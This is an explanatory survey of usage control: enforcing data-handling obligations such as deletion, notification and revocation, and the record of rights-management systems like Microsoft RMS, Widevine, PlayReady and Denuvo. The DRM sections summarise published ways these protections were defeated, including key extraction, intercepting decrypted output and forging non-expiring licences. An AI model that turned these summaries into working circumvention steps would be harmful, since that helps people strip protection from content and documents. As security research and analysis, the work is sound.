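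Pearson and Casassa Mont considered several ways to keep protecting data after decryption. One was a special operating system, but they judged that the available designs scaled poorly or made unrealistic demands on recipients' hardware or operating systems. Trusted hardware might make recipients follow the rules. Watermarks can help protect content but do not enforce a policy.

Nazir and colleagues cite a case that even a guarded operating system might not have prevented. Someone opened a patient's electronic file at BayCare Health System in Florida with the credentials of a medical practice that had legitimate access to records there. A stranger later contacted the patient with photographs of her printed records and a video of the file on a screen. A trust authority would have released the key because the credentials were valid, and the photographs and video would not have carried a policy.

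Before decryption, the protocol ensures that the recipient sees the sender's policy, that it cannot open the record until the authority agrees, and that the authority has evidence of the recipient's promise. How much this helps depends on who has the data. A thief who steals the encrypted file cannot read the record. An institute that wants to comply but has poor records receives the terms with the data, in a form its software can use to schedule the deletion. Against an employee who wants to sell the record, the protocol offers only the log, which may deter misuse and can help investigators narrow down the suspects.

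At UK Biobank, a trust authority would have supplemented the signed contracts with a record of which institution obtained the key to each file and when. It could also have withheld further keys from institutions that had not confirmed deletion, but it could not have established which of them still had the data.

### Use in practice

Companies took an early interest in encryption based on policies. In February 2003 Kacker, Appenzeller and colleagues filed a patent for Voltage Security, a Californian firm, on public keys built from rules about which types of users may read the data. Among widely sold products, Microsoft's Rights Management Services is the most similar to the trust-authority protocol. As Scalavino and colleagues describe it, a server issues a licence containing an access list and an encrypted key, and recipients present the licence to the server to obtain their rights and the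 decryption key. An access list suits a company that wants only certain employees to read a document, but it has no obvious place for the patient's requests for deletion and notification.

Sticky policies with richer terms have remained largely a research subject. A Hewlett-Packard researcher who had proposed attaching handling policies to identity data wrote in a 2007 blog post, *Identity = Data + Policies*, that little had changed in commercial identity management since the proposal. Privacy Patterns, an online catalogue of privacy designs, lists policy languages and research proposals under "Known Uses". The five earlier sticky-policy systems in Nazir and colleagues' comparison all come from research publications, the latest of which is Defersha's 2025 doctoral thesis on controlling data in generative AI systems.

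One likely reason is that recipients have to do much of the work. They must process the packages, contact the authority and sign statements to get data that an ordinary contract would give them directly. Pearson and Casassa Mont expected the technique to suit services where the extra trust would justify the expense. Leicht and Heisel (2025), in *Management of Customized Privacy Policies*, point to another obstacle, the number of policies an organisation must manage if every person has their own. They still describe customisable policies as researched but not established in practice. Their proposed system sends each person's policy to all the processors of the data and logs where the data goes and why, much as EnCoRe's registry did.

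*A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026) extends Croissant, a standard format for describing machine learning datasets, with a policy that travels with the description. The paper contrasts this with control systems for AI agents, which check each action against rules for the agent that requests it. Those rules don't travel with the dataset. The profile cannot identify callers, so the dataset's policy cannot be used to check whether an agent is still acting within its assigned scope. A trust authority can check both the data's policy and the requester's credentials, but only when the requester asks it for a key.

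## Why obligations are harder to enforce than permissions

A trust authority can withhold a key until the institute promises to delete the patient's record, but it cannot make the institute keep the promise. *Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin) divides a provider's requirements into provisions, which concern the past and present, and obligations, which concern the recipient's future conduct. The institute's accreditation is a provision because the hospital can check it before sending anything. The patient's three terms are all obligations.

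*A Policy Language for Distributed Usage Control* (Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues, 2007) further divides obligations into usage restrictions, such as "research only", which forbid certain uses, and action requirements, such as deletion and notification, which demand an action. Most people mean action requirements when they say "obligation". This second division matters more for enforcement because software can block a forbidden use next year in much the same way as it blocks one today.

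### Why refusing is not enough

A monitor enforces permissions by refusing acts, but a party breaks an obligation by failing to act. If an institute must delete a record by the end of 1 March and does nothing, it breaches the obligation at midnight without attempting anything the monitor could refuse. From 2 March the monitor can block every attempt to open, copy or send the record, but the record will still be on the disk. An enforcer therefore has to either delete the record or detect that nobody has deleted it and respond, for example with a fine.

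The claim that blocking cannot make up for an omission is the step most open to dispute. If the patient cares only that nobody reads her record after three years, a monitor that blocks all reading gives her what she wanted. However, the block lasts only as long as the monitor does, and a thief who takes the disk bypasses it. How well blocking substitutes for performing the duty depends on the duty's purpose.

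### Safety, liveness and the clock

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out formally what refusal can achieve. He treats a run of a program as a sequence of steps and considers monitors that watch the steps and halt the program when it is about to violate the policy. Such a monitor judges only the run in front of it, cannot look ahead, and must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. If P is the set of permitted runs, P is a safety property when:

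σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ is a run, σ[..i] is its first i steps, and τ is any continuation. In other words, every bad run reaches a point after which no continuation can fix it. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and halts the program if it tries to send a message afterwards.

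A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and any unfinished run can still satisfy it. "Delete eventually" is a liveness property. Even after ten years, the institute might delete the record tomorrow, so there is never a reason for the monitor to halt anything. "Delete within 30 days" is a safety property, because once the deadline has passed, later deletion cannot undo the breach. Schneider likewise notes that, for access to shared resources, a rule against waiting forever becomes a safety property only when it sets a maximum waiting time.

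A deadline is still not enough for a monitor that can only halt programs. Schneider pointed out that some safety properties are beyond such monitors, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012, journal version 2013), explained why deadlines are among them. They separate controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from actions that it can only observe. A tick of the clock is only observable. They compare two rules:

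- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor sees the failure, counts the ticks and blocks logins until enough time has passed.
- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. After a request and three ticks, the run still complies, because the delivery may yet come. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot block a tick. If it halted the program earlier, it would also stop runs that were about to comply.

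The 30-day deletion rule has the same form as the delivery rule. In general, a monitor that works by halting the system can enforce a policy only if every violation becomes final at an action the monitor can prevent. Basin and colleagues also show that if a finite-state machine can express a policy, software can check in advance whether the policy is enforceable, although the check may take a great deal of computation. No general procedure can do this for the richer class of policies expressed as context-free languages.

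| Rule | Safety property? | Monitor that only blocks acts | Enforcer that can also delete and send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the record only for research | yes | works if it can tell the purpose | works if it can tell the purpose |
| Delete eventually | no | fails | works once someone picks a deadline |
| Delete within 30 days | yes | fails | works |
| Tell the patient before each transfer | yes | works | works |
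| Tell the patient within a day after each transfer | yes | fails | works |

### Acting before the deadline

An enforcer that can delete a record itself does not need to stop the clock to prevent a missed deadline, because it can act just before the deadline. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) studies enforcers that can both suppress and cause actions, but only in response to something the system does, so they cannot ensure that a file nobody touches is deleted on time. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents WhyEnf, a tool that can also issue commands before any tick of the clock.

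WhyEnf's rules are formulas in metric first-order temporal logic, which combines "before" and "after" with numerical time limits and with variables for people and records. One rule, based on the right to erasure in European data protection law, is:

□(∀c, d, u. deletion_request(c, d, u) → ◇[0,30] delete(c, d, u))

The formula means that whenever a user u requests deletion of data d in category c, the system must delete it within 30 days. The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ◇[0,30] means "at some point in the next 30 days". Whoever sets up the enforcer also lists which events it can cause (here, deletion), which it can suppress (using data), and which it can only observe (consent and deletion requests).

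In the paper's worked example, a user requests deletion on day 10 and the system reports nothing more until day 50. WhyEnf records a duty with 30 days left, counts down to zero on day 40, and orders the deletion just before the clock moves to day 41. An enforcer that could only react to reported events could not have acted until day 50, ten days too late. If the system had deleted the data on day 20, WhyEnf would not have intervened.

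The tool also identifies rules it cannot enforce. One version of data minimisation requires the system eventually to use whatever it collects. WhyEnf rejects this rule because, in the test setup, it could not block collection or make the system use the data. A rule that the system must eventually delete all collected data is enforceable only if someone sets a deadline, which makes the rule stricter.

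Time limits in this logic are constants, which is awkward for sticky policies if one patient wants data deleted after three years and another after five. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of vehicles communicating with roadside equipment, faces the same problem because its time limit depends on the request. Its software calculates the final deadline outside the logic and passes it in as data, so the check only compares times. A hospital could do the same with each patient's deletion date.

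To test WhyEnf, Hublet and colleagues took a log of 5,630 events that a real system had recorded over 515 days and replayed it at much higher speeds. WhyEnf kept up with each of the six enforceable rules at 400,000 times the original speed, or about 51 events per second, with a maximum delay of 96 milliseconds. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tool, EnfGuard, which enforced 38 of 39 test policies in real time. On the same desktop computer, both tools handled the deletion rule at 3,238 events per second with delays of at most 2 milliseconds. EnfGuard was faster on the longest privacy formula, handling 810 events per second compared with WhyEnf's 25.

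Speed is therefore no obstacle to a three-year deletion rule. But the WhyEnf tests measured how fast the enforcer decided what to order. They deleted nothing, because the researchers had no access to the system that produced the log. In a real installation, developers also have to make the system's actions report the right events, which Hublet, Basin and colleagues call instrumentation in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (2025). If copying a file to a memory stick reports no event, the enforcer has no record of the copy. The institute also has to give the enforcer the power to delete files on its machines.

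### Control and observation

Research on distributed usage control offers two strategies. A control mechanism runs at the recipient and prevents breaches. An observation mechanism sends the provider signals about what the recipient does, and the provider penalises breaches. Hilty and colleagues designed the Obligation Specification Language (OSL) to express requirements for both. OSL is a temporal logic with operators for phrases that are common in real policies, such as "within", "at most five times" and "only these uses". With one day as the time step, the patient's deletion rule becomes:

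within(1095, Efst((delete, {(object, record)})))

Efst refers to the start of an event, so the 1,095 days run from the moment the institute has received the record and committed to the terms. Before designing OSL, the researchers interviewed public administrations, data protection officers, health care providers, military organisations and companies about their requirements. They found no duty to act "eventually" without a time limit, so in practice time limits cause more difficulty than liveness. They also translated parts of OSL into XrML and ODRL, two digital rights languages (ODRL has its own duties), so that existing copy-protection software could enforce OSL policies.

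*Mechanisms for Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and colleagues, 2008) describes four kinds of control mechanism, which can block a use, delay it, modify it or carry out an extra action. The first three respond only when someone attempts a use. Deletion needs the fourth kind, and the paper's "Eraser" deletes an object a set number of days after it is stored, without waiting for an attempted use. The design assumes that the recipient keeps the data in a secure store and that everything leaving the store passes through the mechanisms. The researchers concede that someone can always photograph the screen.

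According to Pretschner, Massacci and Hilty in *Usage Control in Service-Oriented Architectures*, observation suits businesses better than control. A company that processes data for others has a reputation and contracts to protect, and it will more readily report on its own systems than let a customer control them. But this makes the rule weaker. "Delete within 30 days" becomes "confirm within 30 days that the delete command has run", with a penalty for not confirming.

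Pretschner and colleagues require that anyone who breaks the weaker rule has also broken the original one, so that the provider never penalises a compliant recipient. That holds only if confirmations are automatic and always arrive. Any of UK Biobank's 700 silent institutions that did delete their data would still have received the penalty. The researchers accept that someone who breaks the original rule has not necessarily broken the weaker one, because a recipient can confirm the command and still have the data.

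In *Monitors for Usage Control* (2007), Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues built a prototype of the provider's side. On a 1.6 GHz processor, it tracked 1,000 obligations at once, with a signal arriving every 150 milliseconds on average, and processed every signal in under 100 milliseconds. They assume that the signals are accurate, complete and safe from tampering or blocking, but leave open how to ensure this. According to *Distributed Usage Control*, a provider that can neither control nor observe a duty must rely on the recipient's commitment and perhaps a later reminder.

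### Copies, proof, conflicts and absent parties

A deletion command reaches only the copies that the enforcer has on record. Under one of the WhyEnf rules, when a user asks for deletion, the system has 30 days to notify every third party that received the data. It can do this if it logged each transfer, but the notice doesn't delete the third parties' copies. The delays also add up. If the hospital takes 30 days to notify the institute and the institute takes another 30 to notify the research team, the team may not hear about the request until day 60.

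Proving deletion is harder than proving most other acts. The institute can prove that it notified the patient by producing her reply, but to prove that no copy of the record remains, it would have to account for every disk, backup and mailbox it has used. *Distributed Usage Control* therefore accepts evidence that the delete command ran, though this doesn't rule out copies elsewhere.

Duties can also conflict in ways that prohibitions cannot. A monitor can satisfy any number of prohibitions by refusing everything, and Schneider shows that halting monitors combine easily, because running two together enforces both policies. But if the patient requires deletion after three years and a funder requires the institute to keep its research data for five, the institute cannot satisfy both. A subtler conflict arises if the institute deletes the patient's address and then cannot notify her about a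 transfer of her test results.

Software can detect some conflicts in advance. WhyEnf rejects a policy that would require it to both cause and suppress the same type of event. Pretschner and colleagues found that one mechanism's action can trigger another, sometimes in a loop, and forbid such combinations. Neither approach can determine whether the patient or the funder should prevail, so somebody has to decide that when the institute accepts the data.

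A duty can outlast whoever took it on. The institute may close in the second year, or the only employee who knows about the scheduled deletion may leave. A prohibition on use still holds when the computer storing the data is switched off, but a scheduled deletion does not happen. Basin and colleagues' delivery rule applies only while the system keeps running, which is reasonable for a delivery but does not help with a record on an abandoned disk. The same difficulty arises for a subagent that finishes its task within minutes.

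### Making access depend on the duty

The main remedy is to make the duty a condition of something the recipient wants to do, which a monitor can then block if the duty is unmet. Hilty and colleagues note that a rule to notify the data's owner before each use is a usage restriction, because it forbids use without prior notice. Pretschner and colleagues give a commercial example called "Subscription", which blocks a song unless the customer has paid within a set number of days, so payment is a condition of listening rather than a duty.

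A lease applies this idea to the patient's record. The institute stores the record encrypted, and its software may open it only with a key that expires after 30 days. The hospital renews the key until the three years are over. The lease thus replaces "delete after three years" with "do not open without a current key". The new rule has the same form as the one about logins after a failure, so a monitor that can only block acts can enforce it.

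A lease also eases two of the difficulties with deletion. If the institute closes, nobody has to remember to delete the record, because the key expires unless someone renews it. Forgotten backups also become unreadable if they contain only the encrypted version. The record still exists, however, and anyone who kept a working key could open it.

A lease works only if the institute's staff cannot obtain the key or the decrypted record. Hewlett-Packard's protocol does not meet this condition, because it gives the institute the key. A lease needs a component on the institute's machine that uses the key without revealing it and erases it on time. If an employee can export the decrypted table even once, the institute can keep using the data whether or not the lease is renewed.

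A deposit needs no such component. Suppose the institute pays the hospital €20,000 at the start and gets it back when it confirms deletion. The institute then loses money if it doesn't confirm, whereas under an ordinary contract the hospital has to chase the institute for an answer. With deposits, UK Biobank would probably have received more of the 700 missing confirmations. But the confirmations could still be false, and a €20,000 deposit will not deter someone who can sell the data for €50,000.

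Conditions of access have little force once the recipient has everything it wanted. A team that has published its paper may not care whether it loses access to the record. Such conditions can also do harm. If a hospital ward loses access to a patient's record because a notification server is down, a rule meant to protect her privacy has put her in danger. An emergency override would avoid that, but staff could also use it to get around the rule.

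### Notifying the patient

The patient's third term might oblige the institute to message her within a day of passing the record on. If the institute forgets, a monitor that can only block actions cannot help, because the transfer was legitimate when it happened. A proactive enforcer could send the message itself before the deadline. Otherwise, the hospital could require a copy of each message and penalise the institute when one is missing, but the hospital would first have to learn of the transfer.

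If the rule is written as a condition, it forbids the transfer until the message has been sent. The institute's monitor holds the record until it has confirmed this. If the system crashes after the message is sent but before the record is released, the patient is notified of a transfer that never happened, which is better than a transfer without notice. The designer also has to decide what counts as notice. If sending the message is enough, a message to a dead email address satisfies the rule. If the patient must acknowledge it, a patient who never reads her email can block the research indefinitely. Neither version stops an employee from sending the record from a private account.

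### Stopping when told

Suppose the patient withdraws consent at 10:20 and the hospital sends the institute an instruction to stop. Hilty and colleagues include this case among their usage restrictions, where the recipient must not use a document after the provider revokes it. Once the instruction arrives, a monitor can enforce the rule by blocking further use. But the institute's software allows use until it receives the instruction, so the research continues if the connection breaks or an administrator blocks the hospital's messages.

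The alternative is to give the institute permission that expires unless the hospital renews it. If the hospital renews it every hour on the hour, a withdrawal at 10:20 takes effect by 11:00 even if the connection fails at 10:21, because the institute must stop when no renewal arrives. Renewing every minute would cut the longest delay from an hour to a minute, but the hospital would have to send each recipient 1,440 messages a day instead of 24, and an outage of a few minutes at the hospital would halt every project that uses its data. The right interval depends on whether forty more minutes of unwanted use or an interrupted analysis does more damage. For the patient's record, an hour seems tolerable, since stopping cannot undo earlier use.

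## Rights management on machines the sender does not control

Since the 1990s, software companies have sold components that can use a key without revealing it, as a lease requires. Digital rights management (DRM) puts these components into film players, music software, e-book readers and games, and enterprise rights management puts them into the programs that open a company's documents and email. These products are the largest deployed tests of usage control. In *Formal Security Analysis of Widevine through the W3C EME Standard*, Delaune, Lallemand and colleagues name usage control as one of the security goals of streaming in web browsers.

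Park and Sandhu assume that the monitor on the recipient's machine resists tampering, the property DRM vendors have found hardest to provide.

### Encrypted content, a licence and a client

In each product, the seller encrypts the content, which can then travel over any network. A licence states what the recipient may do with it. Software or a device that the seller trusts, called the client, identifies itself to a licence server, obtains the decryption key, and shows or plays the content as the licence allows. In Park and Sandhu's example of protected PDF files, the client was Webbuy, a plug-in for Adobe's Acrobat Reader, and the licence was called a "voucher".

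Streaming works the same way. According to *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022), a network supplies the encrypted film and a licence server supplies the keys, which only the DRM module on the viewer's device can retrieve. Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady are two of the main DRM systems.

Microsoft's Rights Management Services (RMS) apply the design to office documents. Grothe, Mainka and colleagues (2016), in *How to Break Microsoft Rights Management Services*, describe the steps in detail. Suppose a manager at the institute wants a colleague to be able to view a report but not print or edit it:

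1. The manager's copy of Word encrypts the report under a random key. It attaches a publishing licence, which contains the key and a list of who may do what, and which only the rights server can decrypt.
2. When the colleague opens the file, Word sends the server this licence and a certificate that identifies the colleague.
3. The server checks the list and returns a use licence containing the key and the colleague's rights, encrypted for the colleague's account.
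4. Word decrypts the report and switches off printing and editing.

The server works much like Hewlett-Packard's trust authority, except that the key is meant for Word and not for the person using it. The policy stays attached until Word opens the file. Word can interpret the policy easily because one company wrote the software at both ends and the rights are simple ones such as "view", "edit" and "print". Enforcement depends entirely on the client software.

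### The argument that it must fail

A short argument, familiar to anyone who has worked on copy protection, concludes that no such client can hold:

1. The recipient must be able to see, hear or read the content.
2. The recipient owns the machine that decrypts it.
3. The recipient can therefore obtain the key, the decrypted content or a copy of the output.
4. One success is enough, because the resulting copy has no protection and anybody can copy it again.

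Each step is roughly right for a film on a home computer. For other content and other recipients, some of the steps are weaker.

### Reading without holding the file

Grothe and colleagues accept that anyone allowed to view a file needs access to the decrypted content in some form. They therefore regard removing the protection as always possible and offer only ways to make it harder.

A proposal by Yu and Chiueh avoids decrypting the document on the recipient's machine. A trusted server opens it, carries out the recipient's edits and sends back only a picture of the page. UK Biobank's cloud platform likewise keeps data off researchers' machines. The recipient can still read the content without ever holding the file, but must be connected to the server for all work, and the server's operator must check whatever leaves it.

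People can use a program, unlike a film, without seeing all of it. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, presented in 2002, Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues considered it easier to tie a program to one computer than to protect a film, because the program only has to resist tampering, while a film player also has to keep secrets. They added that attackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then.

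### Owning the machine and controlling it

The buyer of a film usually has full control of their home computer, so vendors scramble the client's code to make the keys inside hard to find. An attacker can study that code without interruption for as long as necessary.

Grothe and colleagues thought it obvious that someone with full control of the operating system and permission to view a document could defeat any software-only rights management product. Most staff lack that control, since the employer owns the laptop and they cannot change its operating system. The researchers set out to show that an ordinary employee could defeat these products too.

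Grothe and colleagues needed only the right to view a Word document, not administrator privileges, to make an unprotected copy. They also altered a protected document so that it still appeared to be the original author's work and was still marked as write-protected. Both attacks worked on Microsoft's on-premises server, its Azure cloud service and Office 365. The researchers concluded that RMS can enforce only all-or-nothing access. A recipient who can open the document can do anything with it, whatever the licence allows.

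The forgery is arguably the worse result for a company, because staff may trust a protected document more than an ordinary one. An employee could change an instruction from the chief executive and pass it on. Having the last authorised editor sign the content would fix this flaw, but a signature does not stop anyone from removing the protection.

Microsoft acknowledged the findings and classed the attack as a limitation of policy enforcement. Its security team replied that limits on printing or modifying content a user may legitimately open are "not guaranteed by cryptography or other hard technical means". Grothe and colleagues agreed about removing the protection, but pointed out that signatures could have prevented the forgery.

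Hardware that keeps secrets from a machine's owner challenges the second step more directly. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023) explains that the middle of Widevine's three security levels decrypts a film in isolated hardware but then returns it to the ordinary part of the device for display. Commercial pressure also limits the use of such hardware. *Microsoft Warbird and PMP*, Security Explorations' account of research on PlayReady, reports that none of the streaming services tested required hardware protection on Windows. Requiring it would have turned away paying customers with older computers, which is probably why none did.

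### Keys, files and screens

The most damaging way to defeat a client is to extract its keys. In 1999 a program called DeCSS removed the encryption from DVDs. Biddle and colleagues recount that its code spread through websites and newsgroups and on T-shirts, although American law made it a crime to develop such tools.

The designers of AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, expected keys to leak, so they made it possible to revoke a compromised player and stop it from playing later discs. In early 2007 hackers published keys from software players. The licensing body revoked them, but by the end of May hackers had published a key for the newer discs.

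In 2024, Security Explorations, a commercial research lab, obtained keys from Microsoft's PlayReady on Windows 10 and 11. It verified the keys cryptographically for Canal+ Online, Netflix, HBO Max, Amazon Prime Video and Sky Showtime, and used keys from Canal+ to decrypt high-definition films. Amazon said it had no evidence that anyone had used the technique against Prime Video. The lab hoped to sell its research to Microsoft, so it had a reason to stress how serious the flaws were, but the cryptographic check does not depend on its opinion. The lab gave Microsoft the full research package in November 2024. Eleven months later, the lab still found one of the weaknesses in the current version of Windows 10.

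Some attackers do not need the key, because the client outputs the content decrypted. In *Defective by Design*, Roudot and Sabt (2026) examined Widevine on desktop computers, where it runs entirely in software. They found that its output is unprotected and fairly easy to intercept. The audio is decrypted but still in its original compressed form, as is the video in a common configuration. In other configurations, an attacker can recompress the video frames with negligible loss of quality. Roudot and Sabt built an attack that saves any Widevine-protected content as a playable file on Linux and Windows, and tried it on premium streaming services.

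A recipient can also defeat the rules without taking the content out of the client, which the four-step argument omits. In *Narrowbeer*, Roudot and Sabt (2025) studied how Widevine's client depends on its surroundings for time and random numbers. They found that a subscriber could produce licences that never expired, and that people without a subscription could reuse them on other computers. The lease on the patient's record could have the same weakness. If the component that holds the 30-day key gets the date from the institute's computer, whoever controls that computer can keep the key usable for years.

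As a last resort, a recipient can copy what appears on the screen or comes out of the speakers. No client can prevent this completely, since the content has to reach a person's eyes and ears. The risk depends on how much someone can copy. Grothe and colleagues left screenshots and photographs out of their analysis because such copying does not scale well. They argued that their own attacks mattered because those attacks made large leaks practical.

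One photograph of a screen can capture a patient's diagnosis. Photographing a table with a row for each of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers, at 40 rows to a screen, would take 12,500 photographs, or about 17 hours at one every five seconds. Someone would then have to turn the pictures back into data. Software could speed up both steps, but a view-only screen still protects the table far better than it protects the single diagnosis.

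| What the recipient gets | Case | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | PlayReady on Windows, 2024 | Exact copies of films, made outside the client |
| Decrypted content | Microsoft RMS, 2016; Widevine on desktops, 2026 | An ordinary file with no rules attached |
| A licence that never expires | Widevine, 2025 | Continued use inside the client, also by non-subscribers |
| Pictures of the screen | Any product | Adequate for one page, slow for a large collection |

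### One copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues gave the best-known defence of the fourth step. By "darknet" they meant every means of sharing digital copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some users will obtain any widely distributed item in a form they can copy, that people will copy items that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link users to one another. Under these assumptions, a copy-protection system has to stop everyone, because people who can't break it can get a copy from someone who did. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post on the paper, called this "break once, infringe anywhere".

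The arithmetic is unforgiving. If each of n recipients independently leaks a copy with probability p, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a million people receive a film and one in 100,000 is able and willing to publish it, the chance of a leak is above 99.99%. A confidential report sent to 50 employees, each a hundred times as likely to leak as a film viewer, has about a 5% chance of leaking. These probabilities are invented, but for any plausible values the size of the audience matters more than how well the client software resists tampering.

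Biddle and colleagues also distinguished between leaking a film and leaking a method for breaking its protection. They called a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if breaking one client teaches people how to break all the others. DVD encryption was their standard example. In a stronger system, breaking one client doesn't help an attacker break another. This protects the rest of the catalogue, but not films that have already leaked.

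Their conclusion was more conditional than its reputation suggests, because it depended on how fast copies spread. If copies reached everyone instantly, even sophisticated DRM would be useless, but if people shared only within small isolated groups, even weak DRM would be highly effective. Real networks fall between these extremes. In 2002 film files were large and connections slow, so most people found a legal rental at a few dollars more attractive than a download. Faster connections have since removed that obstacle.

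Biddle and colleagues also argued that stronger protection can drive customers to the pirates, because a protected song is less useful to its buyer than a pirated copy without restrictions. They predicted that sellers would probably earn more from unprotected files. The music industry moved in that direction, and Apple began to sell songs without DRM on iTunes in 2007. Film companies kept their DRM and did well anyway. Biddle and colleagues noted that DVDs had sold far better than the industry expected, although their protection was among the worst failures. A film studio can profit from a broken system if enough customers find paying easier than pirating, but a patient whose record is published has no such revenue to make up for the harm.

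### Delay, revocation and casual copying

Big games earn much of their money soon after release, so copy protection can pay for itself even if it is broken after three months. For years Denuvo, a product that makes a game's copy protection harder to remove, offered such a delay. McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, recalls a long period when only Denuvo could stop a major new game from appearing on private piracy sites within minutes of its release. This is a journalist's recollection, and it gives neither the average delay nor the number of sales saved.

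That advantage shrank quickly. According to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026), pirates created a general bypass at the end of 2025 that intercepts Denuvo's checks and answers them. TechSpot reported that pirates bypassed the protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within hours of release. A bypass for *Pragmata* was available before its official launch day, according to The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game*. Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, said it was working on a countermeasure.

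The bypass still requires some effort and trust from each player, since it installs a driver with deep access to the computer. VGC notes that some players do not want to give a hacker's software that much control. They wait for a "crack", a copy of one game altered to remove the protection. In September 2026 Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker, voices38, over 26 games. Two weeks later TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that the main group behind the bypasses had broken up, after a member expressed concern about legal action. Voices38 promised to continue, and PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом защиты Denuvo для Phantom Blade Zero* reports that a different group released a bypass for Phantom Blade Zero on the day the game came out.

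Rights management also allows revocation, which is impossible with an unprotected file, but revocation has a mixed record. In 2022 the lab Security Explorations compromised the certificate of a Canal+ set-top box. The certificate remained valid until August 2024, two years after the lab notified Microsoft. After it became invalid, the lab got its demonstration working again in less than an hour by using the identity of a Windows computer, which the Canal+ licence server also accepted. Revoking every Windows identity would have cut off a huge number of honest customers. Red Hot Cyber's *PlayReady Certificate Leak Forces Microsoft to Step In to Protect Streaming* (August 2025) reported that someone had published PlayReady certificates on GitHub, including some for the tier with hardware protection.

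Revocation works better inside a company, where the administrator knows whose access to end. When an employee leaves, the RMS server can stop issuing them use licences. If existing licences expire after a day, the employee loses access to protected files within a day, but if they never expire, the employee can keep reading any file already opened on the same computer. In either case, an employee who removed the protection from files beforehand keeps those copies.

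The products work best against casual copying. Most people who would forward a song or a report if it took one click will not look for a tool that strips its protection. RMS also protects documents that reach the wrong people. Grothe and colleagues found that someone without the right to view a document cannot get around its protection, even with full control of a computer. If an employee emails a protected report to the wrong company, the recipient cannot open it.

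### Why a leak ruins some secrets and not others

Park and Sandhu distinguish selling content, where the provider usually wants as many recipients as possible, from sharing it in confidence. This difference largely explains why the same technique works better for confidential office documents than for films. A studio has to give its film to millions of strangers, any of whom could supply copies to people who don't want to pay. Biddle and colleagues explicitly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets from their argument because the owners of such secrets do not usually distribute them so widely.

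A tool that defeats RMS is also less useful than a leaked film. An employee with the tool can strip protection from documents they are already allowed to view, but not from those of other departments. If one report in 10,000 leaks, the other 9,999 are still confidential. The exception is a report important enough that leaking it alone does all the damage, such as the plans for a takeover.

In enterprise products, the "break everywhere" point is the company's own server. Huntress' *AD Rights Management Service (Part 2)* describes theft of the server's key as a permanent compromise of everything the service protects, for every user. A film studio worries about its least trustworthy customer, but a company using RMS should worry at least as much about its administrators and anyone who breaks into their machines.

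Film buyers and office workers also have different incentives to remove protection. A film buyer gains from removing it, even with no wish to share the film, because the film will then play on any device. Few buyers expect anyone to notice. An office worker needs a protected report only for work and gains little from an unprotected copy. The employer knows who has access and can dismiss someone who misuses it. For staff who intend to follow the rules, a disabled print button is a useful reminder and does not have to withstand an attack. An employee who has a buyer for the report or is about to join a competitor has more to gain from an unprotected copy.

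The patient's record falls between the office document and the film. The research institute resembles the office in that it wants more data in future and its staff have careers to protect. But its employees answer to the institute, not the hospital, and judging by the listings on Xianyu, some people see health data as something to sell. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If each of the 1,500 or so institutions that UK Biobank allowed to download data had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 78%. A hospital that shares a record with one institute can reasonably rely on rights management to prevent careless copying, but its position becomes more like a film studio's as it shares the record more widely.

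## Remote attestation and trusted hardware

Critics of rights management assume that a machine's owner can read whatever it decrypts. Chip makers have tried to prevent this with trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. Remote attestation is a signed report from the hardware that identifies the software a distant machine has loaded. With both, the hospital could check which program will handle the record before releasing the key, so it would no longer depend on the institute's signed promise to apply the patient's terms.

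### From a key in the chip to a key for the record

AMD's SEV-SNP protects virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server, from the hypervisor, the program that runs them. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how it works. Applied to the patient's record, the process has five steps:

1. AMD builds a secret into each chip during manufacture. A small security processor on the chip derives a signing key from the secret, and AMD certifies that key.
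2. The institute starts a program that the hospital has approved. The security processor hashes each page of memory as it loads and combines the hashes into one value, the measurement.
3. The hospital sends a random number N that it has never used before. The program creates its own key pair and requests a quote, which is a signed report containing the measurement, the machine's settings, and a hash of N and the program's public key.
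4. The hospital checks the signature against AMD's certificates, looks up the measurement in its list of approved programs, and confirms that N is correct and that debugging is off.
5. The hospital encrypts the record's key K for the program and sends it.

In symbols, with H and h as hash functions and PubE as the program's public key:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ∥ H(pageᵢ) ∥ addressᵢ ∥ typeᵢ ∥ permissionsᵢ)

Quote = Sig(PrivChip, m ∥ settings ∥ h(N ∥ PubE))

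Release = Enc(PubE, K)

Each value mᵢ includes the one before it, so changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final measurement m. The random number stops the institute from reusing a quote saved before it swapped the program for another. Including PubE stops the institute from forwarding a genuine quote with its own key. Hewlett-Packard's protocol gave K to the institute, but here only the program can decrypt K, and the hypervisor cannot read the program's memory.

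### Four kinds of hardware

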